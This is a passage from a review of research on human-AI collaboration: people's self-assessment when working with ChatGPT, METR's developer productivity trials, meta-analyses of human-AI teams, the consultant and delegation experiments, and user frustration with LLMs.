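The first study had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in earlier research by Jansen and colleagues. Those people scored 9.45 on average. In the statistical model Fernandes and colleagues used, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with ChatGPT. But the two groups took part years apart, and the question about the score was worded differently.

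For the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. They also promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate, in case people had not been trying.

| Group | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate | Chance of being more confident in a right answer than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 62% |
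| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 62% |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 61% |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. The doubling in the first study therefore probably came from differences between the samples.

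The comparison looks worse for AI if one counts errors. People using ChatGPT made 6.7 mistakes on average and estimated that they had made 2.9, or 43% of the actual number. People without AI made 10.3 and estimated 6.4, or 62%. Someone deciding whether to check her work needs to know how many errors are left in it, and the ChatGPT users underestimated that number by a larger proportion. But both groups' estimates were about four errors too low, and four is a larger share of a smaller total, so the difference in percentages may not reflect any difference in how people monitor themselves.

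The May 2024 version of ChatGPT got about a third of the problems wrong. Current models would probably solve nearly all of them. If people pasted in the questions, scored 19 and still guessed they had scored 17, the same habits would lead them to underestimate their work. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the model as well as the person, so "overestimates AI-assisted work" poorly describes anyone's lasting ability.

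Participants also had to use AI. At work, people may not ask AI about a problem they find easy, and deciding when to ask is part of the skill. Solving logic problems with five answer options is also very different from writing a report or a plan, where people may not know what a perfect score would look like.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves most, while those who do best slightly underestimate themselves. They argued that answering well takes the same knowledge as recognising a good answer, so poor performers can't see their mistakes. Many people expected AI to worsen this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, by giving beginners polished work to be proud of.

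Some researchers, including Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, think the effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose nobody in a class has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses 13 out of 20. Students who scored 6 have overestimated by 7, and students who scored 18 have underestimated by 5. The usual graph appears, even though the weak students know as much about their own performance as the strong ones. Luck adds to the pattern, because some of the lowest scorers had a bad day and reasonably expected to do better. But Jansen and colleagues, among others, found the effect again in large samples.

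Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate a general tendency to overestimate from poor information about oneself. In their model,

actual share correct = Φ(θ)

share the person thinks is correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is skill, b is the tendency to overestimate, and σ is noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. Φ is the inverse of the function z in the formula for d′, and turns a distance on the normal curve back into a proportion. If σ is 1, b shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount. If σ is larger, estimates bunch together regardless of skill, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern appears.

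For the people without AI in the earlier research, the model gives b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78. Someone who solved 5 of 20 problems would estimate their score at about 8, and someone who solved 15 would estimate about 14. For the ChatGPT users in the first study, b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01, so the corresponding estimates are about 8 and 17. On these figures, AI hardly changes the estimates of weak performers but makes strong performers overestimate themselves too.

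In the raw scores, low scorers still overestimated most.

| Score with ChatGPT, first study | People | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

Under the model, this slope can arise without the Dunning-Kruger effect, since a person who already scores near 20 has little room to overestimate. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, because they were largely handing in the same system's answers. With so little spread, a low score may mean that ChatGPT happened to give that person worse answers, so the data are weak evidence about how skill relates to self-knowledge. In the second study, the estimates of σ were 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without, and their plausible ranges overlapped.

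Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's statement that the effect "vanishes" with AI. It is safer to say that the effect flattens, because Fernandes and colleagues allow that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did. That would not mean that less skilled people had become better at judging their own work.

### Knowing about AI

Fernandes and colleagues also gave ChatGPT users a questionnaire on AI literacy, in which people rate their own technical understanding, critical judgement and practical use of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second), but did not score any higher.

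A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, so this is a weak tendency, although it appeared twice. It may also have little to do with AI. People who rate their technical knowledge highly may also rate their logic highly, and they filled in the questionnaire after the problems, when feeling successful could have affected their answers. The group without AI did not receive the questionnaire. If the same correlation had appeared in that group, boastfulness would be the better explanation. The result does count against using such a questionnaire to pick out people who can be trusted to know how good their AI-assisted work is.

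### Koch's four variables

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong picture because it has only two variables, competence and perceived competence. Without tools, a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's essay, so output is a fair sign of competence. With AI, a novice can hand in something that looks expert. Koch therefore wants to keep track of four things: output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration. He proposes that AI makes them come apart in this way:

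- output improves much more than understanding;
- self-assessment rises about as much as output, because people judge themselves by the finished work;
- calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

On this account, a student who writes a good essay on inflation with AI would think she understands inflation, then discover in an exam that she doesn't. Koch expects the problem to be smaller for people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback.

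The claim about output and understanding has the most support. Koch cites a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students, in which an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores in practice sessions by 48%. When the same students later worked without the tutor, they did 17% worse than the control group. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test their participants without ChatGPT after the problems, so their study can't add to this evidence.

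In the second study, estimates rose by nearly the same amount as scores, as Koch predicts. But the question was how many problems people had solved *using the AI*, and they had solved more, so a higher estimate was correct. Koch's claim is about what people believe of themselves, and the first study has a better measure of that. Forty minutes of improved output did not change participants' opinion of their own ability. Before the problems, they thought they would solve 11.64 without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have solved 11.61.

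Two other experiments support this. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people worked with or without AI and then predicted their scores on a final six-question test. On average, those without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question and those with ordinary AI access by 0.53, but the differences between groups were not reliable. In a dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, students watched a statistics lecture and practised with constant AI access, delayed access or none. Those with constant access predicted lower scores on an unaided test than those who had practised without AI. Practising with AI did harm their learning, so their lower predictions were at least in the right direction, and they seem to have noticed that the AI had been doing the work for them.

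Koch's claim about calibration is the weakest because it is hard to disprove. He says calibration may decline or "stagnate", which also fits the second study, where ChatGPT users were no worse calibrated than people without AI. His four variables are a useful list of what an experiment should measure, but no experiment he cites measures all four in the same people, and he acknowledges that the direct evidence is narrow.

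### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

How sure an AI sounds can also change a person's confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards an AI's stated confidence. The effect lasted after people stopped using the AI, and immediate feedback on the answers reduced it but did not remove it. If an investor who is 60% sure of her own forecasts spends a week using a system that states 95% confidence, she may feel 75% sure when she later works alone, although she has learned nothing about forecasting.

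In Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning task, the people whose plans were worded most like ChatGPT's incomplete plans were more confident afterwards, both in themselves and in the AI.

Drift can also help, if the AI's estimates are more cautious than the person's. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people judged how likely it was that a picture showed a blast, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions, then worked without AI or feedback. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too conservative, another saw corrected ones and a third saw only the category. Seeing the original, miscalibrated probabilities improved people's own calibration, probably because people tend to give probabilities that are too extreme and seeing conservative ones moves their estimates towards the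 middle.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of 184 people's decisions on logic puzzles by 20%. Designers may therefore have to choose between the display that best helps people get today's decision right and the one that best trains their judgement. A cautious AI would presumably make people who are already too cautious even more so.

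### When self-confidence leads people to reject good advice

Lee and Moray's theory implies that inflated self-confidence should make people rely too little on a machine. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this with 249 people, who used an AI's advice to answer multiple-choice logic questions about short texts. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than they should have.

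The researchers also tried a remedy, a tutorial that showed people how well they had really done. It helped some of them recognise their actual level, but it may also have led others to think they were better than the AI. That is a reasonable conclusion for someone who has just avoided a mistake the AI made, but it can still be wrong over a hundred questions. Explanations that set out the logical parts of each argument had no clear benefit.

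Overestimation can thus lead to too little reliance on AI here and go with heavy copying among the ChatGPT users, because people can overestimate different things. A person who overrates her own logic rejects good advice, while one who overrates the AI accepts bad advice, and both will overestimate how well they did. Researchers can't tell them apart from an estimate of the final score, so it makes sense to ask people separately about themselves and the AI, as Fernandes and colleagues did in their first study. In training, telling both people to "be less confident" would help the first use the AI more but might discourage the second from looking for its errors.

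### Programmers who felt faster

People at work often ask themselves whether AI is saving them time, but unlike a test question, this one has no answer key. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs about the time saved with measurements. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not pick easier ones for the AI.

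Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

These people were experts doing familiar work, and they could check the time. But each did only about 15 tasks, seven or eight of them with AI, and tasks vary so much that nobody could detect a 19% difference by looking back over them. Judging whether AI saved time is also harder than judging whether an answer is right, because they couldn't know how long the same task would have taken the other way. Their mistake was to be sure AI had saved them time when they couldn't tell from experience. Perhaps the work felt faster because it took less effort, or because they remembered the seconds in which code appeared and forgot the time spent reading and repairing it.

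The slowdown finding itself may well be out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the original trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
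| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the new figures as unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving is likely to be larger than the one measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part. Working times were harder to measure when programmers used agents, because they did other work while the agent was running.

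A programmer who believed in early 2026 that AI saved him a fifth of his time may therefore have been right, but that wouldn't mean he had become a better judge. He could have held the same belief all along while the tools improved until it became true. The second trial can't show whether programmers' judgment improved, because those with the strongest beliefs were the most likely to decline to take part.

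The same doubt applies to people's estimates of the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind. If so, knowing about a bias can make people more modest, though we don't know whether the staff were also more accurate. An early look at public output suggested to METR that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

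### Attempts to improve self-monitoring

Making people stop and think about their AI-assisted work can be a remedy if they judge it badly. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* compared people who wrote essays with ordinary AI to others whose AI included prompts for planning and reflection. Nearly 300 of them rated their own habits before and after the first essay. Agreement that they break tasks into steps fell from 3.83 to 3.24 among those with ordinary AI, but stayed at about 4 among those with the prompts. The prompts seem to have helped people maintain a habit that AI otherwise displaces.

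The prompts had no reliable effect on the other four habits, which were setting goals, monitoring progress towards them, organising time and evaluating whether one has reached them. Monitoring and evaluating matter most for judging finished work. People also rated the AI as less helpful when it came with the prompts, which is a problem for any company that hopes to sell it. All of these results rely on people's own reports of how they think, which are doubtful evidence because the main finding in this field is that people misjudge themselves.

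*Designing Against Deskilling* instead compared participants' predicted test scores with their actual scores. Some participants received feedback on their thinking, some a reward for effort and some both. The feedback reduced how much work people handed over to the AI, but it did not make them better at predicting their scores. Participants who received feedback underestimated their scores by 0.60 of a question, compared with 0.53 for those who had only the AI, and they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

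Other researchers have varied what people see of the AI's reasoning. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems like those in the law-school test, with the model's answer alone, with its full reasoning first, or with a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People who saw the summaries solved no more problems than those who saw only the answers. *Knowing (Not) to Know* studied experts who made repeated predictions in their own field and could pass any of them to an AI. According to Koch, explanations improved the experts' judgement of their own ability when it was easy to see from them how the expert's reasoning differed from the AI's. An expert who finds out that the model doesn't use something she always considers learns where each of them is likely to go wrong, whereas a fluent account of why an answer is right mostly gives her another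 reason to agree with it.

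## Experiments on dividing tasks between people and AI

Researchers have tested whether people hand the right tasks to an AI system, and whether the person and AI together then outperform whichever of them is better alone. It is much easier for the pair to outperform just the person. For example, a weak chess player using a good program will beat a weak player without one, but the program might have played better on its own.

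### Do pairs beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than people or AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, that shortfall puts the average human-AI pair at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results alone.

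The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on these tasks, but better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine filling-in, so the work is easy to divide. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

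The 2024 result is mostly about taking advice, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance. Pairs in those three beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but this estimate was again too uncertain to rule out chance.

The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people were better, pairs beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. One study in the collection used AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and pairs 69%, so the pairs would have done better to follow the AI every time. With photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right and pairs 90%. If the partners' mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right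 on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so pairs could in principle have beaten the better partner on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Few of these experiments used generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a newer collection by having AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers.

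| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pairs compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pairs compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two collections hardly overlap, so the similar pattern is a real replication. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because it shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the models studied are probably well behind current ones.

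In the newer experiments, pairs beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person means beating the better partner, so the gain of 0.46 found in 2024 seems to have shrunk or disappeared. Experiments in which the person and AI handled different parts of a task had better results compared with both people alone and the better partner. This only weakly supports dividing work over sharing every decision, because the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and people who design an experiment with divided labour may pick tasks that divide well.

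### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known trial of AI in office work took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven line between what AI does well and what it does badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it.

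About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and received grades about 32% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task gained most, improving by 31% compared with 11% for the upper half, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

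The other consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) |
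|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% | 7.3 |

If the AI corrected nobody's mistakes, it misled about 16% of the consultants who would have found the answer without it. Among those who had also had the introduction, it misled 29%. The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance. But the introduction slightly raised grades on the shoe task, so learning to get more out of AI may have made people more willing to use it where they shouldn't have. Consultants with AI also wrote more persuasive memos even when their recommendation was wrong, which would make the error harder for a manager to catch.

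This was a single case, chosen because the AI failed at it, so the drop of 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. But capable people, working on familiar material with their bonuses at stake, did not notice where the AI's ability ended.

The trial's first report, in September 2023, described two styles among people who solved the brand case with AI. "Centaurs" keep some parts of the work for themselves and give others to the AI. "Cyborgs" work together with the AI throughout, for example by starting a sentence for it to finish. A follow-up analysis of 244 consultants added a third group, "self-automators", who paste in all the material and hand over nearly the whole task. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* gives the shares as 14% centaurs, 60% cyborgs and 27% self-automators. Centaurs were the most accurate and about as persuasive as cyborgs. *The Three Ways Professionals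 Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation himself in Excel. Among self-automators, 44% submitted the AI's output unchanged.

These results don't show that people should work like centaurs, because the consultants weren't assigned a style, and those who already saw how to solve the case had less reason to let the AI lead. There were also only about 34 centaurs, and the design of the case favoured them. On the shoe task, where GPT-4 was strong, people who kept the main analysis to themselves might have produced worse work and taken longer.

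The follow-up doesn't test stronger models either. Its 244 consultants are almost certainly the same people who had GPT-4 for the brand case, since the number, task and model all match. In a later trial at Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals developed product ideas. PYMNTS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it, and that teams with AI had the most creative results. This agrees with the shoe task, but the trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how much the people added. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect AI to become good at more tasks as models improve, and METR's second trial with programmers suggests that this has already happened for some. A consultant who still went by what GPT-4 couldn't do in 2023 would now be doing work themselves that AI does well.

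### Why people delegate badly

In an experiment reported in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories each time. Some could press a button to give a photograph to an image-recognition program. They knew how accurate the program was overall but, unlike the consultants, couldn't see the AI's work before deciding what to do, and they never saw its answers. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the program's.

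In another condition, the program delegated to people. For each photograph, it scored how likely its best answer was to be right. If the score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, a person's answer counted instead.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to people | 87.0% |
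| Perfect delegation (right whenever either partner is right) | 89.9% |

The program achieved about 78% of the improvement that perfect delegation would have given it, while people achieved about 13% of theirs. People's gain was so small that it could have been due to chance, and they would have scored higher by delegating everything. The program benefited even from weak partners, and only three of its 146 pairings did worse than the program alone.

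When photographs were easy, people delegated sensibly, handing fewer of the easiest ones to the AI. Their choices among hard photographs had no pattern. They handed over about 18% of the photographs that only a fifth of people could identify, and about the same share of those that three fifths could identify.

Fügener and colleagues then tried to find out why. They recruited 453 new people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For another group, the computer delegated those photographs automatically. People who received the advice largely followed it, so a dislike of machines can't explain the poor results. But the advice raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and automatic delegation raised it by 2.7. Neither group did reliably better than the program alone.

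The researchers blame a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that people don't know what they know. That is partly right, but the participants had some sense of their own ability. In the group without a rule, the answers people kept were right 43% of the time when they rated their certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. These ratings show more self-knowledge than those of the ChatGPT users in the law-school experiments. But a four-point scale and a single cut-off waste much of this information. Handing over a photograph rated 3, for example, helps only if the AI has a more than 68% chance of getting that photograph right. So a person also needs to know which kinds of photograph the AI tends to get wrong, and she can't learn that from its overall accuracy of 77%.

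Explanations might supply that knowledge. Koch reports that in the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), clear explanations improved both the experts' self-knowledge and their delegation. This is more encouraging than most results on explanations, perhaps because of the type of decision. A person deciding which cases to hand over can use an explanation to work out which ones to keep, and not only as a reason to accept an answer. The participants were also experts, who could compare the explanations with their own reasoning.

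### Trivia teams that learned

People did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The 23 participants were experienced quiz players who formed nine teams and chose two AI teammates for each game from a pool of 16. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI, but in different ways.

In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and teams lost points for interrupting with a wrong answer. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop it from answering by itself for the rest of the game. One team did so right after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ. By the researchers' estimate, eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those teams achieved 79% of what perfect foresight would have given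 them. But they muted too late 73% of the time, usually after the AI had already lost them points. In the 18% of cases where they muted too early, they did so by almost ten questions out of twenty, giving up on a useful AI after a few early mistakes.

In the other part, the team agreed on an answer, saw its two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
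|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of its two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were more accurate than a perfect choice between the two AIs' answers would have been, partly because in 5.5% of cases the team worked out a correct answer that nobody had given at first. Teams kept 98% of their own correct answers and adopted 94% of the correct ones that an AI offered. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

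This is complementarity, with some reservations. Each team had two AIs, and part of the gain came from comparing them, which a program could also do. The individual AIs' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from about 30% to 80%, so the best of them working alone might have come close to the teams. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI, which newer models may not have.

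Quiz players had three advantages that the people sorting photographs lacked. They found out quickly whether an answer was right, saw the AI's answer before deciding, and often recognised a correct answer they couldn't have produced. Fügener and colleagues describe poor delegation as a fundamental limit on how well people can work with AI, but that limit may be specific to the conditions of their experiment.

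### Who should go first?

The quiz teams answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. A person could also start from the AI's draft, or finish her own work and ask the AI to criticise it. The figures from the photograph experiment make it possible to estimate what each order puts at risk. Person and program were both right on 58.8% of photographs, only the program was right on 18.2%, only the person on 12.9%, and neither on the rest. If the person sees both answers and chooses one, then

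share correct = 58.8% + 18.2% × a + 12.9% × c

where a is how often she accepts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and c is how often she keeps her own when only she is right. The next table applies rates from other experiments, and two invented ones, to these photographs.

| Behaviour | a | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clings to her own answer (rates from the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations) | 39% | 69% | 75% |
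| Always defers to the AI (invented) | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| Mostly defers, but catches some errors (invented) | 90% | 30% | 79% |
| Chooses as well as the quiz teams | 94% | 98% | 89% |

Answering first protects c, because the person has her own view to defend. Seeing the AI's answer first can displace what people already know, as in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. But answering first can lower a, because people cling to what they have said. In the quiz, when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. As AI improves, cases in which only the AI is right tend to become more common relative to those in which only the person is right. Clinging then becomes the more harmful mistake, and answering first becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. It may still be worth doing as practice, for the reasons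 Bainbridge gave.

If the AI goes first and hands over only the cases where its confidence is low, as the image program did, the person needn't choose between answers. This was the most successful arrangement in the photograph experiment, but it depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. The image program's confidence scores averaged 76.9%, almost exactly its accuracy. The quiz AIs' scores were far less reliable. Teams were right only 52% of the time when they relied on those scores to revise an answer. A company that lets a language model decide which cases to send to its staff would first have to test the model's confidence on the company's own cases.

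There is less evidence on AI as a critic. A person can check a specific problem that the AI points out, whereas she can mainly just accept or refuse a rival answer. In the quiz, explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Some centaurs also used AI to refine work they had already done. A fair comparison would need an experiment that randomly assigned people to different orders of work on the same task, and neither result comes from one.

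### When should a person stay out?

If AI alone does better than a person and AI working together, the best division of labour may be to give the AI everything. Skill at dividing tasks would then mean little more than knowing when not to intervene. Many of the results above support this. On average, people working with generative AI do worse than the better of the two alone. People who could delegate photographs to a program did worse than the program, and the ChatGPT users in the law-school experiments scored slightly below ChatGPT alone. The case gets stronger as models improve, because people can help less.

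For many tasks with a clear answer, this conclusion is correct and people who care about the result should accept it. But deciding to stay out also takes judgement. Although the image program beat the average person, a quarter of those working alone scored 81% or more, and at least one identified all 100 photographs. These people would have done worse by delegating everything, but they had to know how good they were to realise that. Results also differed widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. In the 2026 analysis, about 94% of the variation in how pairs compared with the better partner came from something other than sampling error.

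Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can be worth including people who make the pair less accurate on average if they prevent rare, very costly errors. Suppose that in 1,000 loan decisions an AI makes 20 errors, 18 costing £100 each and two costing £100,000 each. With a reviewer there are 35 errors, 34 costing £100 each and one costing £100,000, so the total cost falls from £201,800 to £103,400. But reviewers may not catch such errors, because people are poor at watching for rare events. The pooled results don't show whether they do, because they treat gains in speed, accuracy and quality alike.

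Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers on the consultant trial, told Walsh that she would warn against automating critical tasks but that repetitive, low-risk ones seem fine. This is sound advice when the person adds something to the work. But by the checking rule, a reviewer who can't spot the AI's mistakes provides no protection. Better tests, a second expert or a limit on what the AI may do would help more than another sign-off.

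Another reason to keep people involved is responsibility. A doctor or a director may have to answer for a decision by law, and patients or shareholders may reasonably want someone who can. She doesn't have to redo every decision to do this, but could choose which cases the AI handles alone, inspect a sample and stop the system if the results get worse. If she approves whatever the AI produces, she takes the blame without exercising any of this control.

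The argument from context is that people know things nobody has told the AI, such as why a client rejected a similar plan last year. This is plausible, but the brand case supports it less than it seems to. The decisive clues were in the interviews supplied with the case, and GPT-4 missed their meaning, so a stronger model might understand them. A better test would give the person relevant knowledge that isn't in the files and measure whether she notices that the AI needs it.

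Goals are harder to hand over to an AI. In the "AI alone" condition of each experiment, researchers had already picked the task, written the instructions and decided what counted as a good answer. Somebody has to do this at work too, and a nurse deciding whether to take a job abroad has no set rule for what counts as a good answer. An AI can help her think about what she wants, but whether it sorts photographs better than she does has little bearing on whether she should let it decide. So far, most research doesn't settle even the narrower question of accuracy. Of the 451 experiments in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 54 measured how well the AI performed alone.

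## Studies of frustration, flattery and motivation

Nearly all the studies below record what people feel while they work with AI. They describe the frustration and over-confidence that Qadir and Khan say users ought to manage. None of them tested emotion regulation by teaching people to change those feelings, or act on them differently, and then measuring whether their work improved.

### Frustration

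In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 software engineers, 35 in industry and 27 in universities. About 55% of the emotions the engineers described after a wrong answer from an LLM were frustration or feelings that can turn into it, such as annoyance. Another 28% were milder or sadder, including disappointment, guilt and indifference. Angry engineers mostly blamed the model, while disappointed or guilty ones often blamed themselves for writing a bad prompt.

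Engineers commonly became frustrated when a model repeated a wrong answer after several corrections. They also complained of models that misread their request, couldn't do the task or ignored their preferences. One regularly got half-page answers to questions that needed a sentence, and two disliked a model that apologised every time they corrected it.

Most engineers said these failures didn't change their motivation: 48 reported no change, 13 a fall and one a rise. Martinez Montes and Khojah credit resilience and coping, but also note that engineers saw the model as one tool among several. Someone who can use a search engine or their own experience instead loses little when a chatbot fails, and needs no special emotional skill to carry on. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it relied on people's memories and measured neither coping nor the quality of their work.

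After an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 usually changed the prompt and tried again. Whether that is sensible depends on how often they have already failed. If an attempt takes 3 minutes and doing the job by hand takes 20, another attempt saves time on average when its chance of success is above 15%. Someone who began with no idea how often such prompts work should put the chance at one in six (17%) after four failures and one in seven (14%) after five, so she should stop after the fifth. Frustration could make her give up after the first failure, or keep going because she wants the machine to obey. It could also make her notice that she is retrying without making progress.

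If bad answers cause the frustration, better answers should relieve it more than a friendlier manner does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested this with 58 people, who talked to a chatbot whose warmth and competence were each set to low, medium or high, in all nine combinations, and rated their frustration on a seven-point scale. Raising competence from low to high reduced frustration by 2.16 points, while raising warmth from low to high reduced it by 0.74. The comparison looks fair because participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and warmth rose by similar amounts, 2.97 and 2.83 points.

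Most of the benefit of competence (1.95 points) came from the step from low to medium. Current models are probably past that step for most requests, so further improvements may relieve less frustration. The experiment measured only what people felt, so it can't show whether less frustrated people did better work. Still, the result agrees with what practitioners say they want. *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (Murali Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners, who expected less emotional skill from AI than from colleagues but wanted it to adapt to context and negotiate who does what.

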